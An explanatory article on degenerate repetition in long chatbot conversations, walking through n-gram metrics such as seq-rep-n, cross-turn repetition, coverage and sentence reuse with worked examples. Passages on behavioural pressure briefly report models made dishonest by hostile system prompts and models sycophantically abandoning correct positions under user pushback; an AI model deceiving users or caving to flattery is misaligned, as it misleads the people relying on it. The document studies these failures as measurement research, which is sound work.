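# Degenerate repetition in long chatbot conversations and the n-gram metrics that detect it

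## Repetition, long conversations and what "collapse" means here

Degenerate repetition is a fault in the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model repeats the same words over and over, to no purpose, and does not break out of the pattern by itself. *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (2022) describes a model stuck in a loop of the same n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. In a long conversation, the repetition can occur within one reply or carry over from one reply to the next.

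An invented example shows repetition both across replies and within a single reply. A woman tells a supportive chatbot that she is worn out from caring for her father. The chatbot replies, "That sounds incredibly hard, and I'm glad you told me," then asks about her sleep. She answers that her sister refuses to help. The next reply opens with the same sentence before turning to the sister. The reply to her sixth message still opens with it, though the advice that follows has something to do with what she wrote. The ninth reply gets as far as "You are doing your best. You are not alone," then repeats those two sentences until the software cuts it off at the maximum length.

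Real systems have produced both patterns. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) reports that in about a third of test conversations with the base version of Meena, an early Google chatbot, a reply towards the end partly repeated an earlier one. Repetition within a single reply was far rarer in that version. The developers added a rule that discarded any candidate reply sharing a long sequence of words with another turn, and Meena's score for sensible and specific answers rose from 74% to 79%. In February 2023, Microsoft acknowledged that its Bing chatbot could become repetitive in sessions of 15 or more questions, in a blog post on the first week of testing titled *The new Bing & Edge*.

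Loops inside a reply made the news in 2025. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* covers reports from June to early August of Gemini sessions full of repeated self-reproach. PC Gamer (2025) reported that the output in one coding session contained "I am a disgrace" 86 times. A Google product lead called the behaviour an "annoying infinite looping bug" in a post reproduced in Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* (2025). *LZ Penalty* (2025), which proposes a way to discourage such loops, describes them as uncommon but documents another one, by Gemini 2.5 Pro in the code editor Cursor. The Gemini reports show that deployed models fall into loops, but none gives a rate.

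### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. 100 tokens make roughly 75 words, according to a rule of thumb in UVA Research Computing's *Terminology*. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. As *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains, the software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A reply of 300 words takes about 400 such rounds, and the input to each round includes the tokens drawn in all the earlier ones.

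Decoding is the rule that picks the next token from the probabilities. Suppose that after "That sounds incredibly" the model gives "hard" a probability of 50%, "difficult" 30% and "tiring" 20%. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it writes "hard" every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it writes "hard" half the time. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each one to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales them to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.6, "hard" goes from 50% to about 61%. Changing the temperature can therefore make the same model repeat itself more or less without any retraining.

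A chatbot is this procedure with a turn-taking system around it. The software combines the user's messages and the model's replies, in order, into one growing document, the context, which the model continues. The model retains nothing of the conversation between replies. By default, developers send the full history with every request, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. A newer option at Anthropic stores the history on the company's side, so developers don't have to resend it. Developers can also insert assistant messages that the model never produced.

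A chatbot's own earlier replies are part of its input. When the woman's sixth message arrives, the context already contains five replies that begin "That sounds incredibly hard, and I'm glad you told me." Shanahan and colleagues stress that language models readily "carry on in the same vein" once the context contains a pattern. A model trained to continue documents is therefore fairly likely to produce a sixth copy.

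### N-grams and turns

The chatbot's opening sentence has ten words, so it contains seven 4-grams (runs of four consecutive words), from "that sounds incredibly hard" to "glad you told me". Every reply that reuses the sentence repeats all seven. Four is a convenient length because single words such as "the" recur in any text, while a run of four words seldom recurs unless a phrase has been repeated. Some researchers count runs of tokens instead of words.

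A turn is one message in a conversation. Here it means one reply by the assistant unless stated otherwise, but usage varies. Microsoft counted a question and its answer together as one turn when it responded to Bing's troubles by capping sessions at five turns. Within-turn repetition is the share of n-grams in a reply that repeat n-grams of the same reply, and it detects the loop in the woman's ninth reply. Cross-turn repetition is the share of distinct n-grams in the current reply that already occurred in an earlier turn, and it detects the recycled opening.

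### Where the pressure comes from

Much of the recent interest in these counts concerns models under behavioural pressure, meaning anything that pushes a model away from its default behaviour during a conversation. The pressure can come from the system prompt, the user, or an intervention on the model's internals.

A system prompt is hidden text, placed before the conversation, that sets the model's role and rules. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used hostile system prompts to make models dishonest or cold. Llama-3.3-70B scored 24 out of 100 for honesty when instructed to deflect questions about its own mistakes, and 93 when instructed to report truthfully. The text stayed fluent, with coherence scores of 94 and 95, so a hostile instruction can greatly change what a model says without making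 its prose worse.

Users can put pressure on a model just by persisting. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models unsolvable number puzzles and rejected every answer in neutral words, seven times in all. Another language model rated the distress expressed in each reply from 0 to 10. The mean for Google's Gemma 27B rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and one reply rated 10 ended in a long loop of "100 + 100 + 100". Gemini models became self-critical without breaking down, and models from other developers hardly reacted, so the breakdown depends on the model as much as on the pressure. Conversations can also go wrong without a difficult user. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) includes case studies in which the content alone was the cause, as well as others in which the user tried a single manipulative prompt or escalated slowly.

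The remaining source is activation steering, which changes a model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes for each token) while it generates text, without changing its trained weights. Usually a researcher adds a vector that represents a trait, such as honesty, and is derived by comparing the activations behind honest and dishonest replies. The steering coefficient sets how strongly the vector changes the activations.

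Steering counts as pressure because it can do damage of its own, even though Herbster and colleagues used it as a remedy, to restore the honesty or compassion that the hostile prompt had removed. In their ten-turn conversations with a simulated user in distress, uniform steering, which adds the same vector to every token's activation, raised compassion, but the share of repeated 4-grams within a reply also rose, from about 0.04 to about 0.18 by the ninth turn. The hostile prompt and the steering act together in such a run, so separating their effects requires an unsteered baseline, which is the same conversation set-up without the steering.

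Pressure can also change a chatbot's behavior without causing repeated text. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses "persona drift" for a model's gradual departure from the personality its provider specified. A chatbot could drift from patient helper to flatterer without repeating itself, and n-gram counts would not detect the change.

### Four meanings of "collapse"

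Researchers often call what happened in the woman's ninth reply a collapse, which is confusing because related literatures use the word for other things. In connection with repetition counts, collapse means that a model's output starts to loop or becomes incoherent during a conversation. The model itself does not change, so a new conversation normally starts without the problem.

Model collapse is a decay across generations of models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data.

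Mode collapse, or diversity collapse, is a narrowing of the range of answers a model gives to the same request. It follows post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measures it by comparing assistants with the raw models they came from.

In research on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, "collapse" means giving in to the user. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a model that abandons a correct position when a mistaken user argues with it for up to 25 turns.

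These meanings are hard to keep apart because n-gram counts apply to more than one of them. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list a falling number of distinct n-grams among the signals of model collapse, and the degraded models of Shumailov and colleagues produced a lot of repeated phrasing. To test whether the repetition was causing the collapse, Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated text during generation. The next models were worse, with perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) about double the original, so the repetition was a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. *Position* (2025) counts at least eight definitions of "model collapse" in the literature on it.

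With mode collapse, the count of distinct n-grams can rise while a model's answers become more alike in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers to each prompt from successive versions of the model Olmo 3. On creative-writing prompts, a normalised count of distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 in the raw model to 0.80 in the version trained to reason before answering, while a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

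Mode collapse can still contribute to repetition within a conversation. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) considers the simplest case, in which a model ignores earlier turns and draws every answer from the same probabilities. The chance that two draws agree is the sum of the squared probabilities. With ten equally likely answers, that is 10%; if one answer has a probability of 90%, it is at least 81%. Real chatbots do take earlier turns into account, so the formula doesn't predict how often they repeat themselves. But it shows that a model with a narrow range of answers can repeat itself even without pressure or feedback.

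In *SPINE*, the raw version of Olmo 3 often settled into one fixed reply, whatever the simulated user wrote. If that reply contained the correct position, the scoring counted it as holding firm. On questions built on a stereotype, the raw model therefore "collapsed" in only 8% of conversations within 25 turns, against 44% for the version trained to follow instructions. Tang and colleagues recognise the problem, attribute the low figure to non-engagement and leave the raw model out of their further analysis. Judged by repeated text, however, the raw model was the one that had failed. Conversely, a model that gives in politely and in new words has collapsed by the SPINE definition without repeating any text.

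### Why count repetition at all

N-gram metrics are appealing mostly for practical reasons. Counting n-grams takes a few lines of code and almost no computing power, and the same text always gives the same number. Researchers can also run the calculation after every turn to see when the repetition began.

The usual alternative is a judge, a second language model that reads each reply and grades it. Judges can assess qualities that n-gram counts can't, such as honesty or tone, but they cost much more to run and make mistakes of their own. Herbster and colleagues used a judge with 120 billion parameters that reasoned at length before giving each score. Tang and colleagues compared their judge with a human annotator on 100 replies and found a respectable 88% agreement, though the judge was also one of the models under test. When Soligo and colleagues had a second judge re-score 260 replies,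 78% of the ratings fell within one point of the first judge's.

Counting repeated text can also reveal differences that a judge misses. In the honesty conversations of Herbster and colleagues, coherence scores stayed close to the honest baseline under each of the three steering methods they compared, but the amount of text repeated from turn to turn differed clearly between the methods. The coherence score measured fluency, structure and grammar, so a reply can get full marks while repeating half of the previous one.

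Cross-turn repetition tends to rise even in a healthy conversation, because each new reply has more earlier text to match. A user who keeps asking the same question is likely to get the same answer, and a supportive chatbot may have good reason to give a crisis number twice. A rising count alone therefore can't separate repetition caused by a model breaking down under pressure from repetition that would have appeared anyway, and some breakdowns don't show up in the count at all.

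## Counting repeated n-grams inside one reply

The standard score for repetition inside a text comes from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. They named it seq-rep-n, where n is the number of words in each run:

seq-rep-n = 1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams)

A text in which no n-gram occurs twice scores 0, and the score rises toward 1 as the text repeats itself more. It never reaches 1, because even a reply that repeats a single word throughout contains one distinct n-gram.

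Suppose a chatbot writes "I am here for you I am here for you I am here for you today". The reply has 16 words, so it contains thirteen 4-grams. The first five are all different, from "I am here for" to "you I am here". The next seven repeat those five, and the last one, "here for you today", is new. Six of the thirteen 4-grams are distinct, so seq-rep-4, the share of 4-grams that repeat an earlier one, is 1 − 6/13, or 0.54.

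Welleck and colleagues gave a language model 50 words from a Wikipedia article and had it write the next 100. With greedy decoding, the average seq-rep-4 was 0.442, compared with 0.006 for human-written text. They then retrained the model to avoid repeats, which cut the greedy score to 0.058. Crowdworkers found the retrained model's text more natural than the original's in 82% of comparisons. The retraining also made the model's vocabulary more varied, so the preference isn't evidence about repetition alone, but it suggests that the score tracks something readers notice.

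### Three readings of "repeated"

Papers don't always print a formula. Herbster and colleagues describe their within-turn measure as "the fraction of repeated 4-grams inside a single response", and those words fit at least three calculations. On the 16-word reply above, the three give quite different results:

| Reading | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus copies, as a share of all 4-grams (seq-rep-4) | 7/13 | 0.54 |
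| All occurrences of any 4-gram that recurs, including the first | 12/13 | 0.92 |
| Distinct 4-grams that recur, as a share of distinct 4-grams | 5/6 | 0.83 |

The readings also respond differently as a loop goes on. If a reply has 200 words of fresh text and then repeats "I am here for you", seq-rep-4 is 0.31 after 100 words of looping and 0.83 after 1,000. The share of distinct 4-grams that recur is a poor choice for detecting loops because it is about 0.02 in both cases, since the loop contains only five distinct 4-grams however long it lasts.

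Herbster and colleagues probably used seq-rep-4, since it is the established convention. Which calculation they used doesn't affect their comparisons between steering methods, as long as they used the same one throughout, but it does affect comparisons with other papers. If their figure of 0.18 for uniform steering is a seq-rep-4 score, and each repeated 4-gram occurred exactly twice, the same replies would score 0.36 on the second reading and 0.22 on the third.

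### Choices that change the score

Even with an agreed formula, the researcher has to choose n. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports the same metric for several values of n. It studies pruned models, which have had some parts removed so that they need less computing power to run. The table compares 100-token continuations by a pruned Llama-3.1-8B with real Wikipedia text.

| n | Wikipedia text | Pruned model | Ratio |
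|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.62% | 13.28% | 5 |
| 4 | 1.10% | 9.99% | 9 |
| 5 | 0.52% | 8.05% | 15 |
| 6 | 0.24% | 6.79% | 28 |

Longer n-grams separate the model from the human writers much better, because ordinary phrases seldom recur at that length while loops still do. But changing one word changes every n-gram that contains it, so a compromise such as n = 4 is used because a large n can miss a loop with small variations.

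The score also depends on whether n-grams are counted in tokens or words. Four tokens are usually shorter than four words, so a four-token sequence recurs more easily. This may partly explain why Wikipedia text scores 1.10% in the table but only 0.6% in the word-based count by Welleck and colleagues, though the two samples also differed.

The way software handles punctuation also changes the score. With full stops, the example becomes "I am here for you. I am here for you. I am here for you today." If the software strips the punctuation, the score stays at 0.54. If it counts each full stop as a word, the score is 0.50. If it leaves the full stops attached, "you." and "you" count as different words and the score drops to 0.46. All three methods are valid, but a paper should state which one it uses.

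Length is a more serious problem, because longer replies score higher. In ordinary prose, each additional word has more earlier text to match, and in a loop the effect is much stronger. The seq-rep-4 of "I am here for you" is 0.29 when the sentence is written twice and 0.95 when it is written twenty times, although the fault is the same.

Welleck and colleagues kept length from affecting the score by making every continuation 100 words long. Chatbot replies vary in length, so Lee and colleagues dropped the n-gram score when they moved from Wikipedia continuations to answers to instructions. They replaced it with the number of different tokens in an answer divided by the number expected from the same number of random draws. This measure adjusts for length, but it counts only single tokens, so it is of little use for detecting repeated phrases.

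Steering can also change reply length. In Herbster and colleagues' single-turn compassion tests, strong uniform steering, with coefficients of 4 and above, lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Their ten-turn conversations used a coefficient of 2, so length probably explains less of the rise in repetition there. Correcting for length could remove part of the signal, because a model stuck in a loop often fails to stop and the extra length may be a symptom of the fault.

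### Finding where a loop begins

A single score for a whole reply can hide a loop near the end. If a chatbot writes 360 words of fresh text and then repeats "I am here for you" eight times, seq-rep-4 for the full reply is only 0.08. One way to catch such a loop is to score a short stretch of text at a time.

Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, measured repetition in models that listen and speak simultaneously, whose output has no clear division into replies. They calculated seq-rep-4 over windows of 32 words, moving forward 16 words each time. Each window contains 29 4-grams and counts as repetitive if its score is at least 0.30, which requires at least nine 4-grams that repeat earlier ones in the window (9/29 ≈ 0.31). To rule out brief stumbles, they required two repetitive windows in a row and dated the onset to the start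 of the first.

They chose a threshold of 0.30 after looking at real output. In a window that scored 0.10, the model said twice that something had "got to be a laptop". In one that scored 0.21, it repeated a longer clause about leaving something with a bank. In one that scored 0.31, it said "you can just kind of get away" three times. People repeat themselves in the first two ways fairly often, so the threshold seems sensible for casual speech.

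Surrounded by fresh text, the 16-word example would add seven surplus copies to a window, for a score of 0.24, just below the threshold. If "I am here for you" appeared four times instead of three, the score would be 0.41. In the 400-word reply, the last two windows score 0.55 and 0.83, so the rule detects the loop that the overall score misses.

The number of conversations that count as failures depends quite a lot on the rule's exact settings. In 20 long test runs of Moshi, one of the speech models, 14 counted as repetitive under the rule. A threshold of 0.20 gave 17, and 0.40 gave 11. Accepting a single window at 0.30 gave 18. The gap between the original models and the repaired versions that Kim and colleagues tested was still large under every setting.

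Short windows miss repetition that is far apart. A 32-word window can contain nine surplus copies from a steady loop only if the loop repeats every 20 words or fewer, so a chatbot that repeats a long paragraph forever would never trigger the rule.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often nonsense prompts cause models to produce runaway output. In one reply, Qwen3.5-9B repeatedly gave a request for clarification as its final answer, then started to revise it. The passage it kept rewriting was 38 words long, so no 32-word window could contain any part of it twice, even though repetition was almost total when measured over the whole reply.

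### One phrase or many

Seq-rep-n doesn't show whether a text repeats one phrase many times or many phrases once each. Lee and colleagues address this with coverage, the share of a text that copies of a single n-gram occupy:

coverage = (number of occurrences × n) / length of the text

Lee and colleagues try every n from 4 to 16 and keep the n-gram with the highest coverage. In the 16-word example, that could be "I am here for you", which occurs three times and occupies 15 of the 16 words, or 94%. A text counts as degenerate if its coverage is at least 30%. They also use the measure to locate the first tokens of a loop and test what happens when those tokens change.

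As printed, the formula counts overlapping copies of an n-gram in full. For example, a run of eleven identical words in a 100-word text contains eight overlapping copies of one 4-gram. These count as 32 words and push the text over the 30% threshold, although the run makes up only 11% of the text. The formula also counts n-grams that occur only once, and in a short reply one of these can cover more than 30% of the text. Counting each word at most once and ignoring n-grams that don't recur would avoid both problems.

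Lee and colleagues report the percentage of texts above the threshold, whereas most papers report an average score, which can be hard to interpret. For example, Herbster and colleagues averaged their compassion results over 40 conversations at each turn. A mean of 0.18 could come from 40 mildly repetitive replies that each score 0.18, or from eight replies that score 0.90 and 32 that score zero. The second case is a much more serious failure, but it would affect only a fifth of the users.

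The average share of repeated n-grams and the percentage of degenerate texts can move in opposite directions. When Lee and colleagues added a training method called ScaleGrad to their basic recipe, the average share of repeated 4-grams fell from 9.99% to 9.69%, but the percentage of degenerate texts rose from 7.3% to 7.8%. Both changes are small and may be noise.

### Combining several run lengths

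Eshra and colleagues use a score that covers 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams together. For each length they calculate the distinct share, D, which is the number of distinct n-grams divided by the number of all n-grams. They multiply the three shares and subtract the result from 1:

score = 1 − (D₂ × D₃ × D₄)

The metrics count tokens, but the example also works with words. The sentence has fifteen 2-grams, fourteen 3-grams and thirteen 4-grams, with six distinct ones at each length. The product of 6/15, 6/14 and 6/13 is about 0.08, and subtracting it from 1 gives a score of 0.92. The same sentence has a seq-rep-4 of 0.54.

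Multiplying the shares pushes scores towards 1, so thresholds on this scale look stricter than they are. Eshra and colleagues treat 0.99 as severe repetition. If the share of distinct n-grams is the same at all three lengths, that corresponds to a seq-rep score of about 0.78 at each length. A score of 0.99 is still far above normal. In one of their tests, the median reply from Qwen3-14B scored 0.12, even though the prompts were strings of random characters.

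Length was measured separately because a long reply is not necessarily repetitive. One reply by Qwen3.5-9B reached the 20,003-token limit and scored 0.9899, just below the threshold. A reply by GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.9911 with only 636 tokens. Most of it was the word "Short" repeated, but the model then stopped repeating it and asked the user to clarify.

The pair shows that a length limit and a repetition threshold can pick out different replies, but it is a weak example of a long reply without repetition. A long, varied essay would have been better, because the Qwen reply contains thousands of tokens of questions about whether to mention one possibility after another, each worded in nearly the same way.

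### Harmless repetition and disguised loops

All of these measures count matching text, even when the repetition is deliberate. Songs have refrains, contracts repeat the same wording because a variation could suggest a different meaning, and tables and code are repetitive by design. The measures can also miss a real loop that changes slightly on each pass.

The next table compares the measures on six invented texts. The calculations exclude punctuation and assume that nothing else in the texts repeats. "Window" is the highest seq-rep-4 in any 32-word window, and coverage counts each word at most once.

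| Text | Seq-rep-4 | Window | Coverage | 2- to 4-gram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am here for you", 20 times | 0.95 | 0.83 | 100% | 1.00 |
| "Attempt 1 failed, trying again", then the same with 2, and so on up to 20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 76% | 0.78 |
| Song: three 40-word verses, each followed by the same 30-word chorus | 0.26 | 0 | 23% | 0.61 |
| Opening hours: "Monday open from 9 am to 5 pm", and so on to Sunday | 0.45 | 0.41 | 88% | 0.92 |
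| Code for an empty 8-by-8 game board: 64 zeros | 0.98 | 0.97 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Contract: ten 60-word clauses, each ending in the same 12-word proviso | 0.14 | 0 | 20% | 0.39 |

The second text is a loop in which only the number changes, and it has a lower seq-rep-4 score than the song. Each pass has five words, and four of the five 4-grams that start in it contain a number, so they are always new. More generally, if one word changes in each pass of p words, seq-rep-n can't rise above 1 − n/p. Here the limit is 0.20, however long the loop continues.

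Real models produce loops like this. Welleck and colleagues show a continuation about a basketball player who "was named" to one honour after another, with a new date each time. That continuation scored 0.277, while their example of a simple phrase loop scored 0.787. Eshra and colleagues found a more extreme case. Qwen3.5-9B wrote "Wait, I'll check if I should mention that I can write poems", answered "No. Okay." and started again with another word replacing "poems". It went through more than 370 concepts, including unicorns, religion and human anatomy, before it hit the length limit. Only one of the 14 words changes in each pass, but this still keeps seq-rep-4 for that part from exceeding 0.71.

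Coverage does best across the whole table. With the 30% threshold, it flags both loops and passes the song and the contract. The combined score also detects the numbered loop, because short runs fit between the changing numbers. Alternatively, replacing every number with a placeholder before counting raises the numbered loop's seq-rep-4 from 0.19 to 0.95, but it also raises the score of many numbered lists and tables of figures.

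Every measure wrongly scores the opening hours higher than the numbered loop, although a customer would want all seven lines. Both texts repeat a fixed frame with one slot that changes, so n-gram counts do little to distinguish them. The texts differ in whether the reader needs each line and whether the model stops. The opening hours end after Sunday, while a model in a numbered loop may continue until the software cuts it off.

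Recording whether each reply ended by itself is therefore useful and takes no extra work. This check can miss loops that end, as in the 636-token reply, where the model stopped after a loop that a user might never see. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the loop can be in either part. Eshra and colleagues describe one reply by Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5 in which over 14,000 tokens of reasoning, mostly repetition, led to a short and sensible answer. In another, the reasoning was fine but the answer broke down into a single repeated symbol. Scoring only the reasoning or only the visible answer would miss one of these failures.

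## Counting repetition from one turn to the next

A chatbot's reply can contain no internal repetition and still be mostly a copy of an earlier one. To detect the copying, Herbster and colleagues calculate cross-turn repetition from Gₜ, the set of distinct 4-grams in turn t:

cross-turn repetition = (4-grams in Gₜ that occur in any earlier turn) / (all 4-grams in Gₜ)

Suppose a chatbot's first reply is "I am here for you and I hear how hard this is", and its second is "I am here for you and we can take this slowly". The second reply has 11 words and therefore eight 4-grams. Three of them also occur in the first reply: "I am here for", "am here for you" and "here for you and". The second reply's score for repetition from one turn to the next is therefore 3/8, or 0.375. Neither reply contains the same 4-gram twice, so both score 0 for repetition within a turn.

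Because the formula counts distinct 4-grams, a loop adds very little to the score. If the third reply is "I am here for you" written twenty times, it contains only five distinct 4-grams, two of which occurred before. Its cross-turn score is 0.40, barely higher than that of the good second reply, while its seq-rep-4 is 0.95.

The length of the current reply also affects the score. A third reply consisting only of "I am here for you" would score 1.00, because both of its 4-grams appeared in earlier replies. A 300-word reply that contained the whole first reply, surrounded by new text, would score about 0.03. Short replies therefore give erratic scores. Researchers can reduce their influence by adding up the matches from all conversations at a given turn, then dividing by the total number of 4-grams in those replies.

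### Paraphrase and the sentence reuse rate

"That sounds incredibly hard" and "It must be so difficult for you" have no 4-gram in common, so a chatbot could alternate between them forever without raising its cross-turn score. Herbster and colleagues therefore report a second measure, the sentence reuse rate. A program called SBERT turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The sentence reuse rate is the share of sentences in a reply whose similarity to at least one sentence from an earlier turn exceeds 0.8.

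Say a reply has five sentences, and their closest earlier matches have similarities of 0.93, 0.84, 0.79, 0.41 and 0.22. The reuse rate is 2/5. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would raise it to 3/5, so a small change in the threshold can change the rate a lot in a short reply.

The embedding model matters too, because SBERT is a family of models and a similarity of 0.8 doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. Herbster and colleagues give the threshold but not the model, which makes their rates hard to compare with anyone else's, though it doesn't affect comparisons between their own steering methods. Embeddings also tend to place a sentence close to its negation, so "You should call her tonight" and "You shouldn't call her tonight" could count as reuse even though the chatbot has reversed its advice.

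The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a sentence-level measure that doesn't use embeddings. It compares each sentence in a reply with earlier sentences, skipping very short ones. For each comparison, it divides the number of adjacent word pairs the two sentences share by the number of distinct pairs across both. "I am here for you" and "I am always here for you" share three of six pairs, for a similarity of 0.5, although they have no 4-gram in common. The measure tolerates an inserted word but would miss a true paraphrase. It keeps only the highest similarity in each reply, so one recycled greeting counts as much as a reply copied from start to finish.

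Some repetition escapes all of these measures. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to label ten supportive moves, such as validating a feeling, asking a question or giving advice. They then measured how often a move in one reply recurred in the next. The rate was 50% to 56% for three older chatbots, including GPT-4, and 27% for human supporters. Word-pair overlap was also higher for the chatbots, at 0.09 to 0.12 compared with 0.02 for the humans. Embedding-based similarity was nearly the same, at 0.86 for the chatbots and 0.87 for the humans.

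Length probably explains part of that gap. The human replies averaged about 21 words. On the same conversations, two small Qwen models wrote 70 words or more and used over twice as many moves per reply, which makes chance repeats more likely. But Zhan and colleagues also compared how often a move appeared after a reply that used it and after one that did not. The difference was small for humans and large for chatbots. Users were also somewhat less willing to return to a chatbot that kept repeating its moves.

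### Why the scores drift upwards

A simple model shows how far cross-turn repetition can rise merely because each reply has more earlier text to match. Suppose each earlier turn contains a given 4-gram with probability p, independently of the other turns. The probability that one turn lacks it is 1 − p, and the probability that all t − 1 earlier turns lack it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself t − 1 times. The expected overlap at turn t is therefore

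1 − (1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹

With p = 0.02, the score is 2% at turn 2, 7.8% at turn 5 and 16.6% at turn 10, an eightfold increase with no change in behaviour. The next table extends the calculation to turn 20, to replies twice as long and to comparisons that only go back a few turns.

| Turn | All earlier turns | All earlier turns, replies twice as long | Last three turns | Last turn only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
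| 2 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 14.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 16.6% | 30.5% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% |

In real conversations, some phrases are more common than others. A chatbot may write "it makes sense that" in every other reply and "the pharmacist on Elm" only once. Suppose that a tenth of the 4-grams in a reply each have a 20% chance of appearing in any given earlier turn, and the rest have no chance. The overlap still starts at 2%, but it reaches only 8.7% at turn 10, because most of the common phrases have already appeared by then and only they can add to the overlap.

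Unevenness of this kind always lowers the curve. If the turns are independent and the replies stay about the same length, the simple model therefore gives the steepest rise that a growing history alone can produce from a given overlap at turn 2. A growing history can't fully explain a measured score that starts at 2% and reaches 40% by turn 10. The chatbot may be copying itself, its replies may be getting longer, or the conversation may have narrowed to one subject.

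The sentence reuse rate drifts for the same reason. If replies have 15 sentences each, a sentence in the second reply can match any of 15 earlier sentences, and one in the tenth can match any of 135. If each pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching, the expected reuse rate rises from 1.5% to 12.6%.

### Correcting for the drift

Herbster and colleagues account for the drift by plotting the steered conversations beside two unsteered baselines, one with a benign system prompt and one with the hostile prompt. Comparison with the hostile baseline isolates the effect of steering, while comparison with the benign baseline shows whether the steered chatbot repeats itself more than a normal one would. The results can differ because a cold chatbot that writes short, dismissive replies may have an unusual amount of overlap even without steering.

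A baseline is the best available remedy because it accounts for topic and ordinary phrasing as well as the growing history. It works less well when the conversations diverge. In the honesty tests, the simulated user followed a five-turn script, though it could press harder when the model evaded a question. In the compassion tests, a second copy of the model played the distressed user without a script, so by turn 10 the steered and unsteered chatbots were having different conversations, and some of the difference in repetition could come from the simulated user.

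The baseline comparison also needs the right sample size. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that treating each turn as a separate observation exaggerates the amount of evidence, because consecutive turns depend on one another. Forty conversations of ten turns produce 400 replies, but a chatbot that picks up a stock phrase at turn 3 may use it in every later reply. A safer test reduces each conversation to one number, such as its average score or the rise from turn 2 to turn 10, and compares the 40 results with 40 from the baseline.

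A fixed look-back window removes the drift without needing a baseline. If the software compares each reply only with the last three turns, the expected overlap in the simple model stops rising at turn 4. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) and Zhan and colleagues both use the shortest window, comparing each output only with the previous one.

Short windows miss repetition that skips a turn. *CORE* (Pandey, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of conversations between pairs of language models, prints a dialogue in which one model asks "What do you think of the new Star Wars?", then asks about its partner's favourite Star Wars film, then asks the first question again. The repeated question scores 0 against the model's previous message and 1.00 against everything it has written so far. A windowed score is therefore more useful as a check on the full-history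 score than as a replacement for it. If both scores rise, the growing history can't fully explain the increase.

Cutting replies to equal length stops a verbose method from looking repetitive merely because it produces more text, the effect in the third column of the table. It doesn't remove the drift, because the amount of earlier text still grows with every turn. Herbster and colleagues calculate several other measures this way, on the first 50 tokens of each reply. For repetition, this cut keeps the opening, where a supportive chatbot is most likely to recycle a stock phrase, and discards the end, where a loop is most likely to be. Taking a random stretch from each reply would avoid favouring either.

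### Whose earlier words count

"Any earlier turn" could mean the chatbot's own replies or every message in the conversation. Herbster and colleagues don't specify which they use. Suppose a user writes "My sister refuses to help", and the chatbot answers "It hurts when your sister refuses to help." One of the five 4-grams in the answer comes from the user, so the score is 0.20 if user messages count and could be 0 if they don't. Repeating someone's words is a normal way to show you listened, so a chatbot that does it well shouldn't get a worse score than one that ignores the user.

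See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, counted a chatbot's repetition of its own earlier messages (external repetition) separately from its repetition of the other speaker (partner repetition), and also counted repetition within a message. External repetition was by far the worst in their basic model. When they penalised it heavily enough to push it below the level in human conversations, crowdworkers rated the result best. That model is tiny by current standards, but separating external from partner repetition is still sensible and takes only one extra calculation.

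The separation is especially useful in self-play, where two copies of one model talk to each other. Both copies tend to produce the same phrases, so overlap with the "user" will be higher than in a conversation with a person.

Some repetition is also legitimate. See and colleagues set a chatbot to ask a question in every message while applying their penalty on repeated word pairs. Only 80% of its messages contained a question, because the penalty suppressed ordinary pairs such as "do you" and "what is". When they let the model write without the penalty and used it only to choose between finished candidates, the figure rose to over 99%. Counting runs of four words avoids most of these problems, but a phrase like "would you like me to" still recurs in helpful conversations.

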